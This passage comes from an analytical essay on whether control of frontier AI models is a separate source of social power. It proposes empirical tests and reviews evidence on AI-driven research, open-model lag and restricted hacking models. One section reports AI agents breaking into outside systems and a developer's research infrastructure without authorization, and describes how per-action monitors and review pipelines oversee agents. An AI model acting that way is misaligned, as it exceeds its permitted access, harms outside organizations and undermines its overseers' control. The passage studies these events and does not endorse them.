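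In this dispute, however, control of models looked like ordinary economic power. OpenAI used a contract to try to stop a rival from copying its product. Anthropic had acted similarly in 2025, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. The company restricted the programming tool Windsurf's use of Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and two months later it ended OpenAI's own access. Drug companies also limit what licensees may do with their patents, and they are strictest with competitors.

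## Which observations would settle the question?

Both sides can accept every fact about the Cursor dispute. Those who think control of AI is a fifth source see a developer withholding a model to get its way, while those who think AI is only a technique see a supplier protecting its product. To settle the question, researchers need situations in which the two sides expect different results. They can find these using the five tests of a separate source, most of which come from Mann's defense of military power.

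In his 2012 preface, Mann rejects the complaint that he should test hypotheses derived from general theories. He thinks such theories are always simpler than social reality, and that the only propositions valid in every society are banal. The predictions in the table therefore cover only the people who control frontier models over the next several years.

| Test | What to measure | Result that favors a fifth source | Result that favors a technique | Main confounder |
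|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own form | Whether staff who refuse an order can still stop it where AI does the work | The order goes through anyway | Other workers gain the power to stop it | Ordinary automation also removes staff |
| Own holders | What happens to AI controllers who are weak in money, arms, office and following | They keep or gain power for years | They sell out or lose control | Investors enrich almost anyone who controls a frontier model |
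| Own causes | How much of AI progress comes from earlier AI | More than from investment and state demand | Progress rises and falls with spending | Progress also attracts investment |
| Own effects | What users do when a supplier changes its model | They act differently, though price, contract and law stay the same | They switch suppliers or carry on as before | Organizations adapt to any general-purpose technology |
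| Not obtainable through the other four | How long a rich outsider needs to get an equivalent model, and at what price | No price is enough | Money, theft or law is enough within months | Export controls stop some buyers |

### Refusals and weak controllers

Researchers could study organizations that have given much of their work to AI, such as a benefits office, to see what happens when the remaining staff refuse an order or go on strike. If control of AI is a fifth source, such refusals should matter less and less. If AI is only a technique, the power to refuse should pass to the people who maintain the system. Something similar happened in ports. Containers allowed far fewer dockworkers to move far more cargo, yet dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a raise of about 62 percent over six years after a three-day strike in October 2024.

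To test whether control of AI has separate holders, researchers would need to find people who control a frontier model but have little money, no armed force, no public office and few followers. Bar-Yam observes that different groups hold the four kinds of power in an idealized democracy, and he treats the influence of wealth in politics as a sign that economic leaders dominate the others. A comparable sign for AI would be ministers, generals or bankers repeatedly deferring to a model's controllers who had neither paid nor threatened them.

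Such people are hard to find, because investors give money to almost anyone who controls a frontier model. To get around this, researchers could record how rich and well connected the controllers were before they gained control. They could also look for a developer that runs out of money but keeps its model. If governments still made concessions to its managers, that would be some evidence for a fifth source. It wouldn't be conclusive. Governments rescued failing banks in 2008 because many other businesses depended on them, and few people consider banking a separate source of power.

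The OpenAI board that lost its fight with Sam Altman in 2023 had the legal title but not the practical ability that counts as control, so its defeat is not a case of weak controllers losing power.

### What drives progress in AI?

The test of whether something develops from its own causes can be too easy to pass. Even oil does fairly well on it, so it isn't enough to show that AI researchers build on older AI research. A stricter test is whether AI systems themselves now cause more of the progress in AI than investors' money and governments' demand do.

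METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure part of this at Anthropic. In November 2026, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research but considers that figure very uncertain.

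The 80 percent is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. Suppose that Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. AI would account for 80 percent of the additional unit, or 40 percent of the total. Even on METR's estimate, most of the progress would come from researchers, chips and money, unless AI had already been contributing a good deal before the acceleration.

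METR also gives reasons to doubt the acceleration itself. Its calculation relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily verify the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at published models could reasonably conclude that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

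Investment is also hard to separate from progress, because investors pay for the chips that improve the models, and better models attract more investors. A financial crash would help separate them. If investment in AI fell by half and models kept improving at nearly the same rate, that would be evidence for a fifth source. If progress slowed roughly in proportion, it would seem that money had been driving it.

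### Reorganizing around a supplier

Armies, firms, ministries and newspapers will probably reorganize around AI whichever side is right, as factories did around the electric motor. For control of AI to be a fifth source of power, they would have to reorganize around particular suppliers, so that a developer's decisions about a model change what the model's users do.

One way to measure this is to study the effects of a model update. Suppose an update makes a popular model more likely to advise tenants to contest an eviction. Researchers could compare tenants who use that model with tenants who use a rival, before and after the update. If more of the model's users began to contest evictions while the rival's users behaved as before, the developer would have changed their behavior without paying or ordering anyone. Comparing the change over time matters because tenants who were already inclined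 to fight an eviction may have preferred one developer's model from the start.

A change of this kind could still be ordinary ideological power, since a newspaper campaign about tenants' rights might have the same effect. The evidence for a fifth source would be stronger if the developer could also change how a firm approves loans or an army chooses targets, and if the firm and the army couldn't go back to the older model or switch to another supplier. The time and money needed to switch are therefore worth measuring directly, since a supplier has little power over a ministry that can replace it over a weekend.

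### Can outsiders get an equivalent model?

The test of obtainability depends on how hard it is for developers behind the frontier to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can do it. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Such companies could try to invent better methods, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying works better, although the leaders can copy too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

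The most promising method is distillation, the practice behind OpenAI's complaint against xAI. Epoch AI guesses that it could make a company's compute several times more effective, though not ten times. Leading companies could also block it by not releasing their best models.

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. This supports the view that AI is only a technique, because companies with enough money can normally buy compute. Chinese developers are a poor test because American export controls restrict which chips they can buy. If they stay behind, the cause may be the political power of the United States rather than anything special about control of AI. A better test would be a rich company or government that is free to buy the chips, spends as much as the leaders for several years and still can't catch up.

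If governments could reliably obtain models through theft or legal orders, that would also count against a fifth source. The result would be less clear if those models were out of date within months.

Outsiders who can't do any of this can wait for another company to publish a model that is nearly as good, and the measured wait is short. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The 2026 average would be six months if an open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher to count as catching up.

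More recent estimates of the lag depend on the tasks tested. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model was 93 days behind on another general index, and the best American open model was 177 days behind. The best open model had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model.

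In hacking, the lag has usually been longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users because it could build complex attacks on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open model from Zhipu AI had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI.

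All these estimates of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It found that the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released. The lag also depends on developers choosing to publish, so if Chinese developers kept their models private, it would grow even if good models were no harder to build.

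A lag of three or four months is roughly what we would expect if outsiders were simply copying. Epoch AI points out that a rival who learned the leader's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them. The lag would be better evidence for a fifth source if it kept growing while rivals spent as much as the leaders.

### How much is a lead worth?

If the leading models improve at a steady exponential rate, the value of a lead depends only on how long it is and how quickly capability doubles:

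Advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months. A rival four months behind has the capability the leader had one doubling ago, so the leader's advantage is a factor of 2. A rival twelve months behind is three doublings behind, so the advantage is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. Tripling the lead therefore quadruples the advantage.

The doubling time of four months comes from METR's original chart of the length of tasks that models can complete, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to do it. The twelve-month lead is the upper end of an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), he said in May that China was 6 to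 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, a Chinese company released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on important benchmarks.

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Advantage if capability doubles every 4 months | Advantage if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | General index, December 2026 | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 4 months | General index, early 2026 | 2× | 1.4× |
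| 7 months | Upper estimate for hacking, 2026 | 3.4× | 1.8× |
| 12 months | Upper end of Amodei's estimate | 8× | 2.8× |

These figures combine leads measured on benchmark indexes and hacking tests with a doubling time measured on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The calculation is right only if a model that is four months behind on an index is also four months behind on METR's tasks, which nobody has shown. The eight-month column is included because AI may improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

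METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a 10 percent error in the doubling time matters for a long lead, since the advantage from a twelve-month lead would then be a factor of anywhere from about 6.6 to 10.

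An advantage of 2 means the leader's model can complete tasks twice as long, not that its owner has twice as much power. If a rival's model can complete five-hour tasks and the leader's can complete ten-hour tasks, only the leader's model can carry out an attack that takes eight hours, but both can carry out one that takes three. METR's tasks also favor work with a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

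The formula describes the present. It uses the time since the leader was where the rival is now, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. The two gaps are equal if the leader and the rival improve at the same rate, but a leader whose AI speeds up its own research might pull away, making the forward-looking gap longer. This would be evidence for a fifth source on both causes and obtainability, provided the leader wasn't also outspending the rival.

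### Two matched companies

The clearest experiment would compare two actors who are equal in the four sources and differ only in control of AI. Suppose one company, Arden, trains a frontier model and another, Bellamy, owns pipelines. They are each worth $300 billion, employ no armed force, have no officials on their boards and are equally well liked. Bellamy can rent AI models like anyone else, but it can't decide how they behave. Both companies then spend five years trying to get parliaments, banks and other firms to do things they wouldn't otherwise do.

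If control of AI is a fifth source, Arden should succeed more often than Bellamy and in ways its money doesn't explain. If AI is a technique, the two companies should do about equally well, because Arden's model is just a valuable asset, like Bellamy's pipelines.

When researchers match Arden with another company, they should count its model as part of its wealth. Arden's $300 billion includes the value of the model, and if investors already expect the model to help Arden influence governments, it includes the value of that influence too. A company with $300 billion in pipelines is then a fair match. If researchers instead choose a company as rich as Arden would be without its model, Arden will probably do better simply because it has an extra asset, as would a company with an extra oilfield.

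No such pair exists, and one pair would prove little. With many pairs, researchers might find that companies like Arden got their way in 60 disputes out of 100 and companies like Bellamy in 40. They would then have to explain the difference, and they could easily get the explanation wrong.

### The trap of mediation

Suppose Arden succeeds because it sells its model and spends the money on lobbyists. A researcher compares Arden with companies that have as much money and as many lobbyists at the end of the five years, finds no difference, and concludes that control of AI adds nothing to the four sources.

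His conclusion doesn't follow, because Arden got the money and the lobbyists through its control of AI. Statisticians call the steps by which a cause produces its effect mediators. When a researcher holds them constant, the effect disappears even if the cause is real.

Wealth would fail the same test. Rich candidates may win more votes because they can buy more advertising. If a researcher compares only candidates who advertise equally, the effect of wealth shrinks, perhaps to nothing, but that doesn't show that wealth gives no power. Wealth works through persuasion, law and sometimes guards, so if working through other sources made a power reducible, economic power would be reducible too.

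This is the statistical version of Perry Anderson's objection that the state has no form of power of its own, and Mann answered it in the same way, by pointing to landlords.

Researchers can partly avoid the trap by measuring the four sources *before* a company gains control of AI. A company's earlier wealth might explain both why it built a good model and why it influenced parliament, and holding that wealth constant removes this explanation. Researchers should not hold constant the money the company later earns from the model, because that money is part of the effect.

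But this only shows that control of AI has some effect on power. Finding oil also makes a company more powerful than a rival that was equally rich beforehand. If Bellamy were given all the extra money that Arden earned from its model and then got its way as often as Arden, that would show that control of AI works by making money and belongs in the same category as oil. If Arden still did better, it would have an advantage that money can't replace. Governments and markets sometimes create a rough version of this experiment, for example when high oil prices enrich energy companies while AI companies are growing.

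A researcher could also make the opposite mistake. If Arden's advantage survives every adjustment, the researcher may have measured the four sources badly. For example, ministers might defer to the head of an AI company because they admire him, which is a form of ideological power, but a survey of his popularity with the public would miss it.

### Results that would satisfy neither side

Some results would leave the question open even if everyone agreed on the data. For example, everyone who controls a frontier model might also be very rich or hold high office. People who see AI as a technique would then say that it has no separate group of power holders. Their opponents could answer, as Mann does about the Soviet Union, that two sources can fuse without being the same. Neither side could prove its point without a case in which someone controlled a frontier model without having great wealth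 or high office.

A lead that stays at about four months for ten years would be almost as hard to interpret. Anyone willing to wait four months would get an equivalent model, so advanced AI would seem easy to obtain. But the leader would always be ahead, and in four months it could do things that can't be undone, such as breaking into a rival's systems or winning an election.

Governments might also take over the leading AI companies. That would count against a fifth source, because it would suggest that control of AI can be obtained by law. But if a government then used that control to rule with far fewer officials and soldiers, this would confirm much of what proponents of a fifth source have warned about.

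AI systems might come to cause most of their own progress while no person could direct it, as in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. Control of AI would then largely satisfy the causal criterion for a source of social power, but no one would hold it.

The hardest result to agree on would be one that supporters of a fifth source predict. Suppose staff refusals stop mattering, and a few people run ministries, firms and armies with AI. Citizens would still pay their taxes because of the police and buy goods because of the price. The two sides would agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether being able to do without other people counts as power over them.

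## What has been observed so far?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of figures that developers published about themselves, a few outside checks, and disputes in which one side got its way. Most of it concerns the test of own causes, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements in September 2026 of how much of their research AI does. Nobody has yet compared an AI company with an equally rich pipeline company, or observed the last caseworkers in an automated benefits office refuse an order.

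### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) describes how the company produced the figure. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 research tasks. Another investigated how staff and AI had done them, and a third rated AI's contribution on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI.

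The levels run from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level 3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general prompt while a person supervises. Claude worked at level 4 on less than 1 percent of the work in February and on 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

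Claude rated its own contribution, so an error in how it judges its work could affect the rating for every task. A constant error wouldn't explain the rise from 1 to 26 percent, but it could make the 26 percent figure too high or too low.

The share of tasks that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But people still have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is now the bottleneck. Suppose writing code used to take half of a project's time. If writing code becomes eight times faster, the project takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of its original time, so the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would go only twice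 as fast.

In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February self-assessment of the risks of automating AI research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

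AI's effect looks smaller in measures of the pace of progress than in measures of tasks. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace that it could attribute to AI. METR estimated in November that the pace had about doubled, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding. METR attributed only 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

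OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on an experiment nobody uses counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

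These reports also bear on whether control of advanced AI is its own form of power. AI developers are probably among the most automated organizations in the world, so if workers' refusals had stopped mattering anywhere, it would probably be there. But refusals still matter at these companies. Anthropic engineers would hold up the release of code written by Claude if they declined to approve it, and OpenAI's staff still decide what to research and which results to pursue.

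### Could AI progress sustain itself?

If AI models could keep speeding up their own improvement without more money, chips or staff, control of AI would come close to passing the test of own causes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would happen. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if

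Return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at about 1 because they assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They put the last at about 6.5, on a scale based on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

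Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 percent per point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Gains of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

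However, the average could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points, it would be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold. If productivity only doubled over those 8 points, which is the upper end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey, the gain would again be 9 percent per point. The result depends on when the gain happened and how accurately engineers judge their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

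When Anthropic compared decisions made by researchers and models in AI research, its Mythos Preview model did better than the people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. But research also needs experiments, which use scarce compute, and AI may run out of improvements that are easy to find. It may also get better at optimizing whatever a benchmark can check without getting much better at anything else.

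For now, investors finance most of what AI developers spend. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, not on current revenue. AI progress therefore still depends heavily on economic power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI could be building itself in 2027, earlier than his previous forecast of late 2028, but this is a prediction, and his company is trying to make it happen.

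### Capabilities that money alone doesn't buy

Developers now withhold some of their models' strongest abilities from customers who would pay for them, as OpenAI does with the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, to a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company feared malicious users could use the model to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

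Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists the first recipients of GPT-6 Cyber as selected cybersecurity partners, companies' security teams and other trusted defenders. They belong to Daybreak Red, an OpenAI access program for customers with permission to do advanced security work. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI planned to give the model to everyone approved for the program within weeks, and immediately gave them all an older model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Anthropic also has two levels of access. It put safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, on Claude Fable 5 but not on Claude Mythos 5, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*.

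OpenAI reported that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped them write working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. For a time, OpenAI knew about dangerous flaws in widely used software that the software's maintainers did not know about. After OpenAI told them, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began releasing fixes.

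OpenAI neither paid nor ordered Mozilla to do this, but independent security researchers have sent Mozilla such reports for years, and Mozilla acts on them because it wants a safe browser. The case would be better evidence that control of AI is a source of power if OpenAI had used its knowledge to get something Mozilla didn't want to give.

The restricted release is some evidence that control of AI passes the test of obtainability, since a rich company that fails OpenAI's vetting can't buy access. Explosives dealers also turn away some people who can pay, but usually because the law requires it. OpenAI decides for itself who counts as a trusted defender, which gives it some influence over which companies can best protect their own systems.

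But OpenAI's advantage may not last, since open models have been catching up in hacking within months. The leader on the Artificial Analysis index also changes quickly. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead and lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### A president, investors and customers

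Refusing to sell something is easier than getting a powerful person to act. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. The same week, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks governments to do more, arguing that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices are no longer enough.

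*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay asking for regulation and a broader slowdown. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The White House accord the companies got later that month was voluntary.

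Political power prevailed, and the president's refusal was enough. Each developer could pause its own training but couldn't make its rivals slow down, so Pachocki and Amodei needed a government to do it. This episode is fair evidence for the view that AI is only a technique. But the industry was divided. Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely by themselves. Critics have also accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how dangerous they are. If a company asked for rules mainly to seem powerful, its failure to get them is weak evidence about how much power it has.

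According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic made its June proposal days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, when it was worth $965 billion. The proposal depended on rivals around the world agreeing to slow down and on someone enforcing the agreement. No such agreement followed, and Anthropic went on releasing stronger models. Economic power prevailed without any investor needing to order it, because a developer that slowed down alone would still have to pay for its data centers, and investors could move their money to a competitor.

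Business customers have also done well against the developers. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks how much its American customers spend on AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that companies that had signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic said the customer had the stronger bargaining position. Ramp also found that switching between models was getting easier for companies. Its November update, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), reports that the average price of using AI models had fallen 21 percent in a month. It also found that 1 percent of businesses provided 80 percent of what businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic, so losing a few large customers would hurt both developers.

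Ramp has data only on its own customers' spending, and its account of the contracts comes from conversations. Still, economic power prevailed here too, and this time the buyers held it.

Developers also need sites for their data centers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The residents could make AI models harder to build even though they had no say over the models themselves.

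### Do the developers control their systems?

All of this assumes that developers control their systems, but in 2026 agents built by more than one company acted on outside systems without authorization. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into outside organizations during security tests. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training systems after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in September OpenAI promised to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorized behavior and disclosed six cases.

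OpenAI could stop a model more easily than it could slow its research. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI limited where staff could run it. In the following week, the computing used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but staff used the idle chips for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

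Anthropic's figures give some indication of how much supervision it takes to control AI agents. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent takes it. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those records reach a person. Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless, and the figures can't include anything that both systems missed.

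Control seems to be improving. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model did so 99.93 percent of the time, compared with 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, or fewer than one violation in a thousand instead of about 55. But this is the developer's own test, and an agent may behave differently in real work.

Control of AI could be a source of power even if its holders can't reliably direct it, since armies and churches aren't perfectly reliable either. Russian soldiers mutinied in 1917, and Luther was a friar before he broke with the Catholic Church, but military and ideological power remained sources of power. On this view, an occasional unauthorized break-in by an AI doesn't show that control of AI isn't one.

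Developers often can't tell why an AI agent went beyond its instructions, whereas a general usually knows why his soldiers might mutiny. Soldiers want food, pay or an end to the war, and the general can bargain with them or replace a regiment with a more loyal one. Copies of a model share the same training, so they may share the same faults, and adding more copies wouldn't help.

Developers most reliably control whom they sell to, on what terms, and when they turn a model off, but other owners have the same control over their property. They have less reliable control over how their systems behave, which is what would make control of AI a distinct source of power. Supporters of a fifth source can reply that agents that almost always follow instructions are more obedient than any army. But a general whose troops attacked strangers without orders several times a year would have little military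 power despite having weapons and men, and the July attack showed that a rare failure can matter more than a billion routine successes.

### Scorecard

The second column of the table lists what people outside the AI developers measured or could check. Some of their estimates still rely on developers' data.

| Test | Measured or checked by outsiders | Reported by developers | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
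| Own form | Nothing yet | People stepped in on more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks | Whether refusals still matter in a highly automated office |
| Own holders | Trump refused new rules, and Ramp's customers report a strong bargaining position | OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments to set rules | What a controller with little money could get |
| Own causes | METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and Cunningham and colleagues that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining | Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research | How much one more point of capability adds to research now |
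| Own effects | Mozilla is fixing flaws that OpenAI reported | GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new flaws in Firefox | Whether changing a model changes what dependent users do |
| Not obtainable through the other four | Open models trail by about three to seven months, depending on the task | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers | How capable the unreleased models are |
| Whether control exists | The July attack reached a company outside OpenAI | Anthropic blocked one in 47,000 agent decisions | How many unauthorized actions nobody noticed |

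## What institutions would a separate AI power need?

Nobody has settled whether control of AI is a fifth source of power, but legislators, regulators and companies are already making rules for the people who control AI.

### If AI is only a technique

If AI is a technique, the institutions that restrain Mann's four sources can also restrain its use. Competition authorities can block mergers between developers, product-safety agencies can recall dangerous devices, medical regulators can approve diagnostic software, and civilian ministers can decide which weapons an army buys. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to check the statistical models they relied on, including those bought from vendors. A bank answers to the same supervisor whether its bad lending results from an AI system or careless staff.

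Existing law has gaps. Product-safety law mostly covers products on the market, so it may not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI was still testing. But governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs, even though many of these laboratories sell nothing, so a legislature could close this gap without treating AI as a new kind of power.

Existing law also generally bars American federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, whether they own shares in an AI developer or an oil company. The president and vice president are exempt.

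### Keeping AI out of the same hands as other powers

Montesquieu argued in 1748 that there is no liberty where the same person makes the laws and carries them out. If control of AI is a separate power, the same reasoning suggests that nobody who has it should also hold public office, command soldiers or dominate the media. An official who controlled an AI company would have to give up the company or the office, rather than just stay out of some decisions.

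A similar rule already applies to soldiers. Retired American officers must wait at least seven years before they can become secretary of defense, unless Congress makes an exception. Congress made one for James Mattis in 2017 and for Lloyd Austin in 2021, so the rule is easy to waive when a president wants a particular person.

Applied to AI, such a rule would have made Elon Musk choose among the roles he held in early 2025, when he led a cost-cutting effort for the White House and controlled both xAI, a developer of frontier models, and the social network X. Meta would have to give up either its AI models or Facebook and Instagram, and Google would have to give up either its AI models or YouTube.

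One argument for including the media is that small influences add up. Lazar points out that someone who could shift each voter's choice very slightly would have little power over any one voter but a great deal over a closely divided electorate. Suppose 100 million voters are evenly split between two candidates. If a model they all use persuades one in 200 to switch to the same candidate, that candidate gains 500,000 votes and wins by a million.

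A law would also have to define who controls AI. Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many people are subject to it. A company whose model only reads X-rays would score low on the second measure. Legislators tend to use simpler thresholds, such as $500 million in yearly revenue, which measure economic power instead.

### Atomic energy

The United States once built institutions around a single technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a commission of five civilians ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Congress set up a joint committee to oversee the commission and required the commission to keep the committee fully informed. The commission also kept the finished bombs, which the armed forces would have delivered. The armed forces asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, but President Truman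 refused.

This separation didn't last. During the 1950s, most of the bombs passed to the armed forces, which needed them at hand to respond quickly. In 1954, Congress let private companies own reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting and regulating them. Critics said it couldn't do both honestly. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The joint committee, which had become one of the industry's main supporters, closed three years later.

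An international version failed sooner. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written for the State Department, argued that inspectors couldn't reliably stop countries from secretly turning civilian plants into weapons plants. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any national uranium mine would then break the rules, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was for. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no government could get them all by seizing those on its territory.

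The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the plan stalled. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The report's reasoning suits AI better than most of the 1946 act does. Inspectors can see how much computing a company uses more easily than they can see what it is training a model to do. If only an international authority were allowed to carry out training runs above a certain size, any other run that large would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would control the strongest AI but have no army, territory or voters, which fits Montesquieu's argument for separating powers. As in 1946, the obstacle is that the countries that are ahead would have to give up their lead before they could trust the others.

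### Central banks and the fourth branch

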